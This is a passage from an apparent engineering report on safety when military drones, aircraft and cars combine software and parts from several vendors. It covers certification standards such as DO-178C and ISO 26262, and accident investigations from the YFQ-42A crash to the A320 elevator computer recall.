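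The YFQ-42A crash is easy to misclassify in accident counts. General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), issued the day of the crash, called it premature to speculate about the cause. OECD's *AI-Enabled Combat Drone Crashes During Test in California* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public database of AI incidents, presents the crash as a malfunction of the AI system. The cause was an error in weight and balance, so a researcher who used the entry to estimate how often AI pilots fail would wrongly count the crash as one of their failures.

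Anduril's aircraft kept flying during the pause. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, airmen rather than engineers or test pilots flew several sorties, mainly to test procedures for deploying and maintaining the drones. The flights helped the programme's schedule, but they aren't evidence that Anduril's autopilot is better, since a few sorties would be unlikely to expose a fault that takes dozens of flights to appear.

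A crash rate can't be estimated precisely from one crash. If the new autopilot had one crash in 43 similar flights, the 95 per cent range for its crash rate runs from about one flight in 1,700 to one in 8. The uncertainty may be greater still, because Alexander gave the figure after flights had resumed, so the 43 may include flights with the corrected software.

The crash is also weak evidence on whether interfaces or modules are the greater danger. Suppose one hypothesis is that modules cause 80 per cent of crashes in mixed-vendor aircraft and interfaces the rest, and another is that each causes half. A crash is only 1.6 times as likely to be caused by a module under the first hypothesis as under the second. Four module-caused crashes in a row would be more than six times as likely. The April crash can prove only that a mixed-vendor aircraft with a standard interface can still crash because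 of a fault on the safety-critical side.

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said that the crash showed the value of accepting risk during testing instead of in operations. That is reasonable for an uncrewed aircraft over a desert, and the crash did reveal a serious fault before the aircraft entered service. But the Air Force signed the production contracts within weeks of the return to flight, and the later a fault appears, the more aircraft will already have it.

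### Collisions at sea

The US Navy had more trouble with outside autonomy software in 2025. Some of its crewless speedboats run one firm's autonomy software on another firm's hull and onboard controls. During a test off California, a crewless boat made by BlackSea Technologies suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain fell into the water and had to be rescued. The trade publication DefenseScoop first reported the accident.

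Weeks later, a drone boat stalled in another test. While officials worked on a software fault, a second drone boat struck it, rode over its deck and landed back in the water. One boat came from BlackSea and the other from its rival Saronic. Reuters published videos of the collision in August 2025.

A person with knowledge of both accidents told Reuters that software failures and human error had caused them, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Reuters also reported that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The explanation comes from one unnamed person, so it is weaker evidence than a joint review, but it is the most direct report from these trials that problems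 between different suppliers' systems contributed to accidents.

A towed boat might accelerate even if no single program is defective. In a hypothetical case, external software orders a boat to travel to a point at 20 knots, and then its link to the onboard controller fails. The controller stops the engine and stores the order. A crew attaches a tow line, the link recovers, and the controller resumes the order. Neither program has any information about the tow line. This resembles the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software acted on a signal it had stored earlier. Either firm could prevent the accident by requiring a person to confirm an order after any interruption, but someone would first have to notice that neither specification covered the situation.

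A fail-safe that makes sense for one vessel in empty water can be dangerous for a dozen vessels in a crowded exercise. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen drone boats using Anduril's Lattice software had failed during a Navy test that May. The boats rejected their commands and automatically went idle, as their fail-safe required, and became obstacles for the other vessels. Navy personnel warned in a report of potential loss of life.

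The collision between the two makers' boats shows a hazard that a mixed aircraft does not have, because each product in a mixed fleet has to predict how the others will behave. Three software products on two kinds of vehicle give six variants, which can meet in 21 pairings, including two of the same variant. If one maker's boat keeps broadcasting its last speed when its software freezes, and another maker's boat treats old broadcasts as current, the second boat's software will predict that the first has moved out of its way. A fleet that used one firm's software throughout could have the same fault, but one group of engineers would have written both the broadcasting and the receiving code.

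Comparing the boats with the aircraft is not a fair test of two ways of joining software. The boats operated close to other vessels and people, while the Air Force's drones at first flew in controlled airspace with few aircraft nearby. The Navy's boats could have had more accidents simply because they had more chances to collide. Neither service has published the total hours or encounters needed to calculate an accident rate.

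### AI pilots with a human guard

In an earlier experiment, AI pilots from several developers, including Shield AI, EpiSci and PhysicsAI, flew the same aircraft, which kept a proven safeguard. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, ran its Air Combat Evolution programme on the X-62A, an F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI, and the aircraft could also hand control back to them automatically when the experimental software reached a preset limit (Strauss, 2024, *Up to Speed*).

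In effect, the X-62A kept the same monitor and backup while developers changed the AI. DARPA reported in 2024 that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. In September 2023 the aircraft flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, and DARPA said the safety pilots had not needed to switch off the AI during them.

The trials support the idea that a buyer can change experimental software quickly if something trustworthy can overrule it. They don't show that the software was safe on its own. They are also weaker evidence for doing this with the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which have nobody on board. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, promised human oversight whenever weapons are used (Fortune, 2024), but a person who approves a missile launch by radio protects against a different danger than a pilot on board who can take the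 controls.

Developers tested their software for the X-62A, a modified F-16, in simulators first. When they moved it to the real aircraft in December 2022, a DARPA official reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. Pairings of software and aircraft that have flown only in simulation may also behave differently in real flight. The differences seem likely to be larger on a new drone than on an F-16, whose behaviour engineers have studied for decades.

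By September 2026, mock dogfights within visual range had become routine for AI systems, and DARPA was preparing for combat at longer distances, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. Longer range gives a safety pilot more time before a collision, but it also makes the AI depend more on sensors and on information from other aircraft, which may come from still more suppliers.

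### A comparison on Anduril's aircraft

Finding out whether mixing vendors adds hazards requires comparing a mixed pairing with a single-vendor one. Anduril's YFQ-44A allows this comparison because Anduril supplies the airframe and autopilot, while the mission software can be either its own Lattice or a rival's Hivemind. Both products connect through the same standard, so a difference in interface faults would come mainly from the products or from the relationship between the firms.

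The test would be practical if it counted minor faults as well as crashes. Suppose each pairing makes the same number of flights, and engineers record every rejected command, stale message and unexpected response at the boundary. If Lattice has 10 such faults and Hivemind has 20, the difference is about 1.8 standard errors, which chance could still explain. At 20 and 40 faults, the difference would be about 2.6 standard errors, making chance an unlikely explanation. Two pairings might produce that many minor faults during a year of competition, but hopefully not enough crashes to compare.

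Such a count could miss faults, because Anduril's engineers know their own aircraft and can solve a problem by telephone before it reaches the fault log. Anduril also integrates Hivemind while competing against it, so Anduril should not be the only firm deciding which product each fault belongs to. The two products may differ in maturity too. General Atomics is in the software pool, so repeating the comparison on the YFQ-42A with General Atomics' software and Sidekick would help separate the effect of mixing vendors from the quality of one product.

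To show more than whether a flight succeeded, the same log could record how often the autopilot refused a request from each product, how often an operator intervened, and which software version was running. A sharp drop in refusals after an update might mean that the mission software had improved, or that someone had loosened the autopilot's limits. The Air Force could also record how many hours of testing and approval each update needed, which would show whether A-GRA reduces recertification as its designers expect.

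Vendors would probably object to publishing such figures while they compete, because a rival could use a raw fault count in its advertising. The firm that reports faults most honestly could then look worst. The Air Force could reduce that problem by requiring everyone to log faults the same way, having an independent team check the logs, and publishing totals for mixed and single-vendor pairings without naming the products. With only two aircraft makers, outsiders might still guess which product was which, so the Air Force might have to delay publication until it chooses a supplier in 2027.

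## Certification standards in aviation and cars

Makers of civil aircraft and cars have used other firms' software for decades, and both industries have standards for what a supplier must prove about a part before anyone relies on it. These standards record what experienced engineers agreed was necessary, sometimes after an accident. They show where engineers accept a supplier's evidence and where they insist on checking the part again in the finished vehicle, but they do not measure how much safety each rule adds.

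### How much a module has to prove

Before buying a small firm's module that calculates an airliner's centre of gravity from its fuel readings, an aircraft maker has to decide how much harm a wrong answer could do. The YFQ-42A crashed in April after its autopilot got a similar calculation wrong.

ARP4754B, a 2023 guideline from the engineering society SAE International, covers the development of aircraft and their systems. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, ask what would happen if each one failed or gave a wrong result, and decide how rigorously to develop the parts that perform it. If a supplier's software module only shows the pilots a figure to check against their loading sheet, an error might count as "major". If the autopilot relies on the figure with no other check, an error could be catastrophic. The same code therefore needs different amounts of evidence on different aircraft,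 and the supplier cannot work out the amount alone.

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, converts the level into a list of objectives, such as showing that a test covers every requirement.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

The levels also differ in how thorough the tests must be. Suppose the module accepts a fuel reading only if three sensors all report that they are working. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the code. At level A, they must also show that each sensor's report can change the outcome by itself. That takes four tests, one with all three sensors working and three with a different sensor failed each time.

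A firm that developed its module to level C therefore has a lot of work to do before it can sell the module for a level A use. *Best Practices for Developing Safe and Secure Modular Software* (Lim and Di Camillo, 2025) quotes advice that developers of reusable military software consider qualifying it at a higher level than the first customer needs. Qualifying at a higher level widens the market for the module but raises the cost of entering that market.

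ARP4754B also lets an aircraft maker develop two modules to the less rigorous level B if they are developed independently and a catastrophe can happen only when both fail. Buying them from different firms is an obvious way to get that independence, so the rule gives aircraft makers a safety reason to keep two suppliers. Separate teams can still make the same mistakes, as they did in Knight and Leveson's experiment, so the second module should use a different method, such as estimating the centre of gravity from the loads on the landing gear before take-off.

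### Sharing a computer

Airliners used to carry a separate computer for most functions. Newer ones use integrated modular avionics, in which programs from several firms share computers. According to Schrage's *Open IMA* (2023), slides from the Georgia Institute of Technology, the Boeing 787's shared system replaces more than 100 separate units, and Boeing's avionics partners include Smiths Aerospace, Rockwell Collins and Honeywell.

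Sharing computers creates new hazards, because one faulty computer can disable several functions, and programs that worked separately may interfere with each other. DO-297, a 2005 guidance document, divides the work of preventing these hazards into tasks. *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018), guidance from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, describes the four main ones.

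| Task | Usual firm | What it has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Module or platform | Maker of the computer and operating system | The shared services work, and their documents tell users the limits |
| 2. Application | Maker of the program | The program stays within those limits |
| 3. Integrated system | Integrator | All the programs together stay within the limits, and the computer's settings are right |
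| 4. Aircraft | Aircraft maker | The system works in the aircraft |

The firms connect their work through the platform's "usage domain", which EASA defines as an exhaustive list of conditions that users must respect. This list plays the same role as the assumptions in an assume-guarantee contract. For example, the platform maker might allow the centre-of-gravity module 50 milliseconds of processor time in every 200. In Task 2, the module's maker shows that the module never needs more, and in Task 3, the integrator shows that all the programs' allowances fit into 200 milliseconds.

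The operating system then enforces the limits by partitioning, giving each program its own memory and its own slots of processor time. ARINC 653 is the usual specification for this. If a fault makes the module run for 80 milliseconds, the operating system interrupts it after 50 and the next program starts on time. Partitioning would have prevented the delay in the earlier driverless car example, where a new perception module used so much processor time that the planner finished late. But it protects only the other programs, so the faulty module's centre-of-gravity figure would still arrive late, and the autopilot would have to cope with an old one.

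Complying with ARINC 653 does not assure robust partitioning. *Leveraging FACE Conformance Artifacts to Support Airworthiness*, a blog post by Wind River, which makes such operating systems, quotes the standard's own warning about this. Multicore processors make partitioning harder because two programs in separate partitions can run at once and slow each other down by competing for the same memory. The integrator has to test for this on the actual computer.

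When partitioning works, engineers can add a program without repeating the tests of those already installed. DO-297 calls this property "composability". However, EASA makes an exception for programs whose functions depend on each other, such as an autopilot and the mission software that gives it orders. Partitioning can protect the autopilot's memory and processor time, but it cannot protect the autopilot from the dangerous orders described earlier.

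### The second aircraft

Once the first aircraft is in service, another manufacturer may want to use the same centre-of-gravity module. Until 2004, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had no procedure for directly reusing accepted software evidence from one company's project in another's. The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004) created one, which remains voluntary.

The module's developer claims full, partial or no credit for each objective in DO-178. It also lists its assumptions and the work left for whoever installs the module. It might claim full credit for reviewing the source code, but it usually cannot complete the timing, memory and integration work, because the results depend on the aircraft's computer and the other software.

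The FAA issues an acceptance letter only after it has approved an aircraft or piece of equipment containing the module. If the module is unchanged and meets the letter's limits, the next project can normally use it without the FAA reviewing the developer's data again. But acceptance on one project does not guarantee acceptance on the next, and the next manufacturer has to check every assumption.

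Two assumptions could easily fail on the second aircraft. If the module takes 30 milliseconds on the first aircraft's computer and the second aircraft's computer is half as fast, the module will need about 60 milliseconds and exceed its 50-millisecond slot. The second aircraft might also have a fuel tank in its tail that the module does not count. In a 100-tonne aircraft, two tonnes of fuel 20 metres behind the centre of gravity move it back by about 40 centimetres. The module's answer would then be dangerously wrong, even though its code was exactly what the FAA had accepted.

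The FAA's procedure also lets a developer protect trade secrets by putting source code in escrow, where the aircraft maker can consult it without receiving a copy, but the FAA must have access to everything. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) explained that an integrator could take credit for the developer's work without necessarily seeing it. The developer must also keep a list of the module's users and share reports of problems in service, so a fault that one airline finds should reach the makers of other aircraft that use the module. A module shared by several manufacturers can thus accumulate service experience faster than one that each develops alone.

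The letter no longer applies once anyone changes the module. The developer or integrator must then analyse what the change affects, repeat the relevant tests and have the new version accepted as part of a project. The FAA's examples of changes that might affect safety include any that leave less than 10 per cent of processor time spare. An integrator that modifies the module without the developer's help becomes responsible for meeting the objectives itself. A supplier of mission software that releases a new version every month would therefore get little use from such a letter.

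The effect on competition is mixed. An accepted module can enter a rival manufacturer's aircraft more cheaply, which helps its developer compete there. But a newcomer has to find a first customer willing to do the extra work, while an established supplier can already offer an acceptance letter.

The certification credit a module receives also differs between the US and Europe. EASA considers acceptance letters for pieces of software "not feasible" in its system, so it gives formal credit through equipment authorisations. Schrage reports that Thales received the first one for a shared avionics module in June 2019. Even with an authorisation, the aircraft maker has to show that the module suits its aircraft. A draft of the FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)* closely follows the European approach, but the agency's list of software guidance, *Software & Airborne Electronic Hardware*, still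 includes the older version.

### What a FACE certificate covers

A certificate under FACE (Future Airborne Capability Environment), the standard used in the US Army's helicopter software demonstration, shows only that a component conforms to that standard, which is narrower than what regulators assess. An approved laboratory checks each submitted component with automated tests and document inspection. A separate authority then issues the certificate and lists the component in a public registry. The certificate itself cost $949 per component in 2018, plus the laboratory's fee, according to *What is FACE Conformance Certification?* from The Open Group, which runs the scheme.

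The component must meet every applicable requirement, but those requirements concern whether it can move between computers and exchange data in the agreed form. *Validating Modular Applications in the FACE and GCIA Architectures* (Lingg, Paul and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test suite does not verify that a component implements its interfaces and functions correctly. In principle, the centre-of-gravity module could pass even if it ignored the tail tank, provided it sent the incorrect result in the agreed format. The paper proposes three further layers of tests, on single components, on groups of components, and on the full system with real hardware.

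The Open Group itself describes DO-178 as far more rigorous than FACE, and says FACE complements airworthiness approval but does not replace it. A FACE certificate applies to a component, while authorities grant airworthiness to a whole system, so the amounts of evidence differ. Wind River reports that the DO-178C evidence for one version of its operating system consists of more than 65,000 linked files.

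FACE can still help with approval. Its safety profiles restrict what an operating system may offer, which leaves less to verify, and they require partitioning from the start. In 2023 The Open Group published a guide explaining which FACE documents can also serve as airworthiness evidence. The group expects this to save developers time and effort, but its announcement gave no measured saving. Schrage, who favours integrated modular avionics, argues that FACE alone covers neither that nor runtime assurance.

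Suppliers still hope for a "certify once, deploy anywhere" paradigm, which *Safety-Critical Software Integration and Reuse in Avionics* (Wildes and Gilliland, 2026) says open standards and certified operating systems can create. Under the FAA's and EASA's rules, certifying once is realistic for software that rarely changes, such as an operating system, but deploying it on a new aircraft always depends on someone checking that aircraft.

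### Agreements between carmakers and suppliers

The main safety standard for car electronics is ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Carmakers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where it could cause harm (1 to 4) and how hard it would be for the driver to control (1 to 3). The sum of the scores determines the safety level. A total of 10 is level D, the strictest, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Lower totals need only ordinary quality management. Sudden unwanted steering on a motorway would probably score 3 + 4 + 3, which is level D.

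When a carmaker and a supplier divide the work, ISO 26262 requires a development interface agreement. It names a safety manager on each side, specifies who does which safety task and lists the documents the two will exchange. For a camera unit, the carmaker might analyse the hazards and test the finished car, while the supplier designs the unit and works out how it can fail. The agreement is meant to prevent a task from being missed because each firm thinks the other has done it.

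Suppliers often design a part before they have a customer to give them the car's requirements. ISO 26262 lets them develop it as a "safety element out of context", based on assumed requirements. The carmaker that buys the part must check those assumptions against its own car. If one is false, the carmaker can show that the difference does no harm, change the car's design or have the part changed. This is close to the FAA's treatment of reusable software, except that no government agency reviews the part's assumptions.

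An invented example shows how an assumption can get lost. A camera unit can detect its own faults but cannot stop the car from using its data. Its safety manual therefore assumes that the car's central computer will check the unit's fault signal every 50 milliseconds and switch to radar if the signal is on. The carmaker confirms that its design does this and passes the 50-millisecond requirement to the firm that makes the central computer.

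A year later, the car's internal network is carrying too much traffic. The carmaker's network engineers issue a new document requiring status signals, including the camera's fault signal, to be sent once a second. The computer's maker updates its software to match. Nobody tells the camera's maker, since its product has not changed.

If the camera freezes on an image of an empty road while the car is travelling at 30 m/s, the car may cover 30 metres instead of 1.5 before it switches to radar. A car that would just have stopped in time when braking at 8 m/s² would now hit the obstacle at about 21 m/s, or 77 km/h. All three firms followed their latest documents. ISO 26262 requires an analysis of what such a change affects, but the analysis works only if someone has recorded that the 50-millisecond figure came from the camera's manual.

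### How the agreements work in practice

*Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems* (2019) suggests that such mistakes are easy to make. Car industry practitioners explained that carmakers sent suppliers their requirements as documents, which the suppliers entered into their own databases. When a carmaker changed the requirements, the supplier received a new document and had to update the entries and the links between them by hand.

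The practitioners also said that carmakers could not treat safety-critical parts as black boxes, because they needed to see a part's design, requirements and safety case before they could build it into their own safety argument. This took considerable effort, so changing supplier is a lot of work for a carmaker even when the new part fits without modification. Research on aircraft engines similarly found that firms that bought components kept the knowledge to judge them.

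*Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) draws on interviews about security cases, which resemble safety cases but deal with attacks. It recommends a format that firms can exchange with their suppliers and warns that there may be no single party that has the complete case. In the camera example, only someone who had both the manual and the network document could have noticed that they contradicted each other.

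These interviews identify weak points but don't show how often they cause faults. Still, practitioners have little reason to exaggerate problems in their own companies' processes, and engineering theory predicts the problems they describe.

### Parts that learn

A neural network can miss a pedestrian when nothing in the car has malfunctioned, so ISO 26262 does not fully cover this hazard. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that come from the limits of a function or from foreseeable misuse. Developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun shining into the camera. They try to make the known dangerous situations safer and find enough of the unknown ones that the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppliers and carmakers need each other's information to do this, because a supplier may know when its camera performs badly, while the carmaker knows where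 its customers drive. The standard therefore covers work shared between firms and parts developed without a specific vehicle in mind.

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product, lists the topics it must address and leaves the design to the developer. The case must cover the parts the developer bought as well as those it made. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, including training and test data, the argument that the evidence is sufficient, and monitoring after release. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design and testing of complete automated driving systems.

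Under these documents, a carmaker that buys a trained network needs to know its accuracy score, but also what situations the data contained, who labelled them and which ones the supplier never tested. Interviews reported in *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) suggest that the industry struggles to specify this. Companies could not measure the variation in their data consistently, and their processes for collecting data were unclear. They were moving from the traditional arrangement, in which a supplier delivers to a specification, towards joint development projects.

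Joint development should improve safety, because the two firms see each other's data and assumptions, which is the best protection against misunderstanding. But a carmaker that has spent years collecting and labelling data with one supplier will find it hard to switch to another, so joint development may also restore vendor lock-in. Carmakers could reduce that risk by keeping ownership of the recordings and using them to test rival products, as the US Navy did with its sonar.

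Even with good data, a neural network can encounter road conditions that were absent from its training, and *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026) describes making a safety case for a network in those conditions as an open research problem. Aviation has a similar difficulty because developers are expected under DO-178C to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, but a neural network has no specific lines of code that recognise a runway. An SAE committee has been working on a standard for AI in aircraft.

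### One firm answers for the whole

The two industries use different words for much the same arrangement.

| | Aviation | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the required rigour | Effect of a failure on the aircraft | Severity, exposure and controllability |
| How firms divide the work | Certification plans, often using DO-297's tasks | Development interface agreement |
| Part made for unknown customers | Reusable software component | Safety element out of context |
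| Who checks its assumptions | The firm seeking approval, or its integrator | Carmaker |
| Who reviews the safety evidence | Aviation authority or people it authorises | Assessors, who may work for the carmaker or supplier |

Neither the aviation industry nor the car industry forbids or requires vehicles with parts from several vendors, and neither lets the integrator rely on a supplier's certificate alone. Agreement between two industries is better evidence for this approach than the practice of one, although they also learn from each other. *Assurance Benefits of ISO 26262 compliant Microcontrollers for safety-critical Avionics* (2018) examined how chips developed under the car standard could support approval in aircraft, and listed the checks that would remain, including whether the aircraft uses the chip as its maker intended.

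Airliners use parts from many firms and have an excellent safety record, so mixing suppliers is compatible with a high level of safety. But airliners also have trained pilots, strict maintenance and regulators who can see the suppliers' data, so their record does not show that mixing suppliers is harmless under lighter rules. Accident investigators have found that even aviation's rules have failed at times.

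The car industry relies more on the firms themselves. At ISO 26262's strictest level, the assessor must be independent of the team that developed the part, but can work in another department of the same company. An assessor whose employer wants to start production has some of the same reasons to be lenient as the garages in New York. Aviation has some of this problem too, since the FAA authorises some people outside the agency to make findings on its behalf.

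Cars also change faster than aircraft, and a carmaker can now change its braking software overnight. *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* notes that ISO 26262 was written for vehicles whose functions stay fixed after production, and that it gives no process for recertifying safety claims after an update in the field. Carmakers are also moving functions onto central computers, where emergency braking may run beside the entertainment system. Aircraft makers met the same problem with integrated modular avionics, and partitioning is again part of the answer.

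*Software-Defined Vehicle Ecosystems in Transformation* (2026), a review of published research, finds that the old hierarchy of carmaker and suppliers is giving way to networks of carmakers, software firms and chip makers. A development interface agreement suits a customer and a supplier, but ten firms working together form 45 pairs that might need to share an assumption. Keeping track of these assumptions therefore becomes both harder and more important for the carmaker.

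### Software that rivals share

Some carmakers are trying to reduce the number of different interfaces by writing shared software. In June 2025 eleven companies, including BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Bosch, agreed through the German car industry association to develop open-source software for functions that customers do not notice. The Eclipse Foundation hosts the project, called S-CORE. The companies would compete on the driving functions that run on top of the shared software.

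With shared code, every firm can inspect what it is building on, which it could not do with a rival's private platform. But one fault in that code can reach many brands. Lim and Di Camillo warn that a defect costs much more to correct when the same component is in hundreds of thousands of vehicles. Competitors would all have an interest in finding such a fault, but each might leave the search to the others.

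Someone also has to produce the safety evidence. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that ISO 26262 allows open-source modules if their developers followed the necessary safety standards, but that many tools and libraries then common in automated driving did not meet this condition. A project can avoid this problem by following the standard from the beginning. Its software would still be built on assumed requirements, and each carmaker would have to check that those assumptions hold in its own car.

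## Accident investigations: failures between suppliers

Aircraft makers and carmakers have to check each supplier's assumptions against the finished vehicle. Accident investigators see the cases where that check failed or was never done. They can usually examine the hardware, software and paperwork of every firm involved, so their reports give the most detailed account of how parts from different firms go wrong in combination.

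Those reports do not sort accidents neatly by cause. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) defines a contributing factor as one without which the accident would probably not have happened or would probably have been less serious, so one accident can have several. The bureau states that it does not apportion blame or determine liability. To judge whether mixing suppliers mattered, a reader has to work out who made each part, whether it met its specification, which assumption between suppliers failed, who could have noticed, and whether a single vendor would have done better.

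### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its nose suddenly dropped. The command that caused the drop lasted less than two seconds, but the movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously.

The A330's flight-control computers ran Airbus software and received the angle of attack from three units made by Northrop Grumman. This is the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, and a wing stalls when it is too large. Two minutes before the dive, one unit began sending brief false readings, or spikes, marked as valid. The ATSB concluded that the unit had probably been labelling the value of one quantity as another, so an altitude, for example, could arrive as an angle of attack.

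Airbus had designed the computers to handle a faulty unit. They normally used the average of units 1 and 2, but if either strayed far from the other readings, they used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds instead. Suppose, with invented figures, that the true angle is 2 degrees and unit 1 reports 50. The computers hold the value at 2. If unit 1 reports 50 again just as the 1.2 seconds end, the computers average 50 and 2 and act on an angle of 26 degrees. An angle that high would mean a stall, so they push the nose down. Taking the middle of the three readings would have given 2 degrees.

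The Northrop Grumman unit met Airbus's specifications for reliability and undetected failures. Its makers knew of only three such episodes in more than 128 million hours of operation, and its built-in tests were not designed to detect this one. The Airbus software also met the certification rules, because the investigators classed the effect as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic" and one upset in 28 million flight hours was within the range allowed for such effects. However, a single event gives only a rough estimate of the rate. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate could be as high as about one upset in five million hours, which would exceed the usual limit of one in ten million.

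Airbus's engineers had not fully considered the effect of frequent spikes, and peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations in 1991 and 1992 all missed the problem. Northrop Grumman could not have warned them because its own safety analysis had not identified the failure. A single vendor would probably have had the same accident, since neither firm knew anything relevant that the other didn't. Airbus could have found the weakness by feeding its software thousands of random spikes, which would have required no confidential information from its supplier.

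The same unit had produced spikes on the same aircraft in September 2006, without an upset. It worked normally after a restart, which may be why the warning led to no changes. After the accident, Airbus redesigned its software, and Northrop Grumman improved the unit's ability to detect such faults. According to the ATSB, all of Qantas's A330s had an interim version of the Airbus software by November 2009.

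### The Boeing 787's batteries

On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 parked at a gate in Boston. A lithium-ion battery for the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity on the ground, had caught fire. Nine days later another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after a battery failure, and the FAA grounded the model for three months.

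The Japanese company GS Yuasa made the battery for Thales, a French electronics firm that supplied the 787's power conversion equipment to Boeing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) included members from all three companies in its investigation's working group. The NTSB concluded in *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) that a short circuit inside one of the battery's eight cells had started thermal runaway, in which heat speeds up the reactions that produce it. The runaway spread to the other cells.

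Boeing had assumed, partly on the basis of GS Yuasa's tests, that a short circuit inside a cell would affect only that cell. But the battery in those tests differed from the final design that Boeing installed, and GS Yuasa had not tested it under the worst conditions possible in service.

AVweb's *Battery Short Circuit Led To 787 Fire* reports that Boeing had predicted one battery failure in 10 million flight hours, but two happened within the first 100,000. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more failures in that time would have been about one in 20,000.

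The battery's specification was itself deficient, so checking the battery against it would not reveal the problem. FlightGlobal reported that the NTSB blamed Boeing for not requiring a design that could limit the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing. FlightGlobal's *NTSB 787 battery report details quality concerns* also describes the board's worries about inspection at GS Yuasa and about a process in which workers flattened the cells' electrode windings by hand. But the investigators never established what started the short circuit, so it is unknown whether better manufacturing would have prevented it.

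The length of the supply chain probably affected oversight more than design. The FAA oversaw Boeing, Boeing oversaw Thales, and Thales oversaw GS Yuasa, and the NTSB found that this arrangement had not kept cell manufacturing in line with industry practice. A company that made its own cells could have supervised the factory more directly. But it could still have made the same mistaken assumption about how a fire spreads, and the regulator would have had the same reason to miss the error.

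In its recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA for a test of what happens after an internal short circuit. Boeing added insulation between the cells and put the battery in a steel enclosure vented to the outside, a remedy that did not depend on finding the cause. A year after the Boston fire, a cell failed on another Japan Airlines 787 in Tokyo, but the failure did not spread to the rest of the battery.

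### The A320's elevator computer

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet over the Gulf of Mexico. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement within about five seconds, and the aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people had minor injuries. JetBlue's maintenance staff found a fault in the second of the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* (2026). These computers send commands to the surfaces that raise and lower the nose.

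Four weeks later Airbus told airlines to stop using L104, a recent version of the computer's software, saying that ELAC hardware running it was vulnerable to solar flares. High-energy particles from space can flip a bit, a single 0 or 1, in a computer's memory. If the number 2 is stored in eight bits, flipping the highest bit changes it to 130. Aircraft computers guard against such errors by comparing several channels or by storing several copies of important values, so that two good copies outvote a bad one.

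Thales, which made the computer, told reporters that the hardware met Airbus's specifications and that the function in question relied on software outside its responsibility, according to RTHK's *Flight disruption looms after massive A320 recall* (2025). Ten years earlier, Thales' *A320neo flight control computers certified* (2015) had described the A320neo's flight computers, including the ELAC, as "developed by Thales in partnership with Airbus". Both statements can be true, since two firms can develop a product together while each is responsible for different software. But they don't show who had to make sure that L104 would tolerate a flipped bit.

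The cause is still uncertain. The NTSB calls the software's design a "possible contributing factor" in its preliminary account, reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). EASA also describes a computer malfunction as a possible factor in its *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (July 2026), and warns that, at worst, an uncommanded movement could overload the aircraft's structure.

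Even the solar flare explanation is in doubt. Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, told Space.com that solar radiation that day was unremarkable and suggested a cosmic ray from a distant star instead, according to Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?*. France's investigation agency, the BEA, reported in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* that the event probably happened as control switched between the two ELACs.

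The most specific explanation comes from Dewi Daniels, a software engineer who helped write DO-178C. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) guesses that L104 added a function that the computer's other channels did not cross-check, and that the software kept too few copies of critical data. He also describes a better precedent from his work on the Airbus A380's landing gear, where EASA required protection in the software even though the system already had several channels. His team kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits reversed, and could restore a corrupted copy from the other two.

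If Daniels is right, the accident came from a change to the software and not from the choice of hardware maker, since EASA allows the earlier version, L103+, on the same type of computer. According to AeroMorning, Airbus had introduced L104 to reduce the risk of losing control in flight. A module's supplier can thus improve one safety property and weaken another in the same update. A single vendor might have had hardware and software engineers in one building, but it would still have had to check how a flipped bit would affect the new function.

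Keeping software separate from hardware made the repair quicker, because most aircraft needed only the old software. American Airlines expected to spend about two hours on each of some 340 aircraft. Industry sources told Reuters that more than 1,000 aircraft might also need new hardware, which takes longer. But the same computer was on so many aircraft that the recall covered about 6,000, more than half of the world's A320 family.

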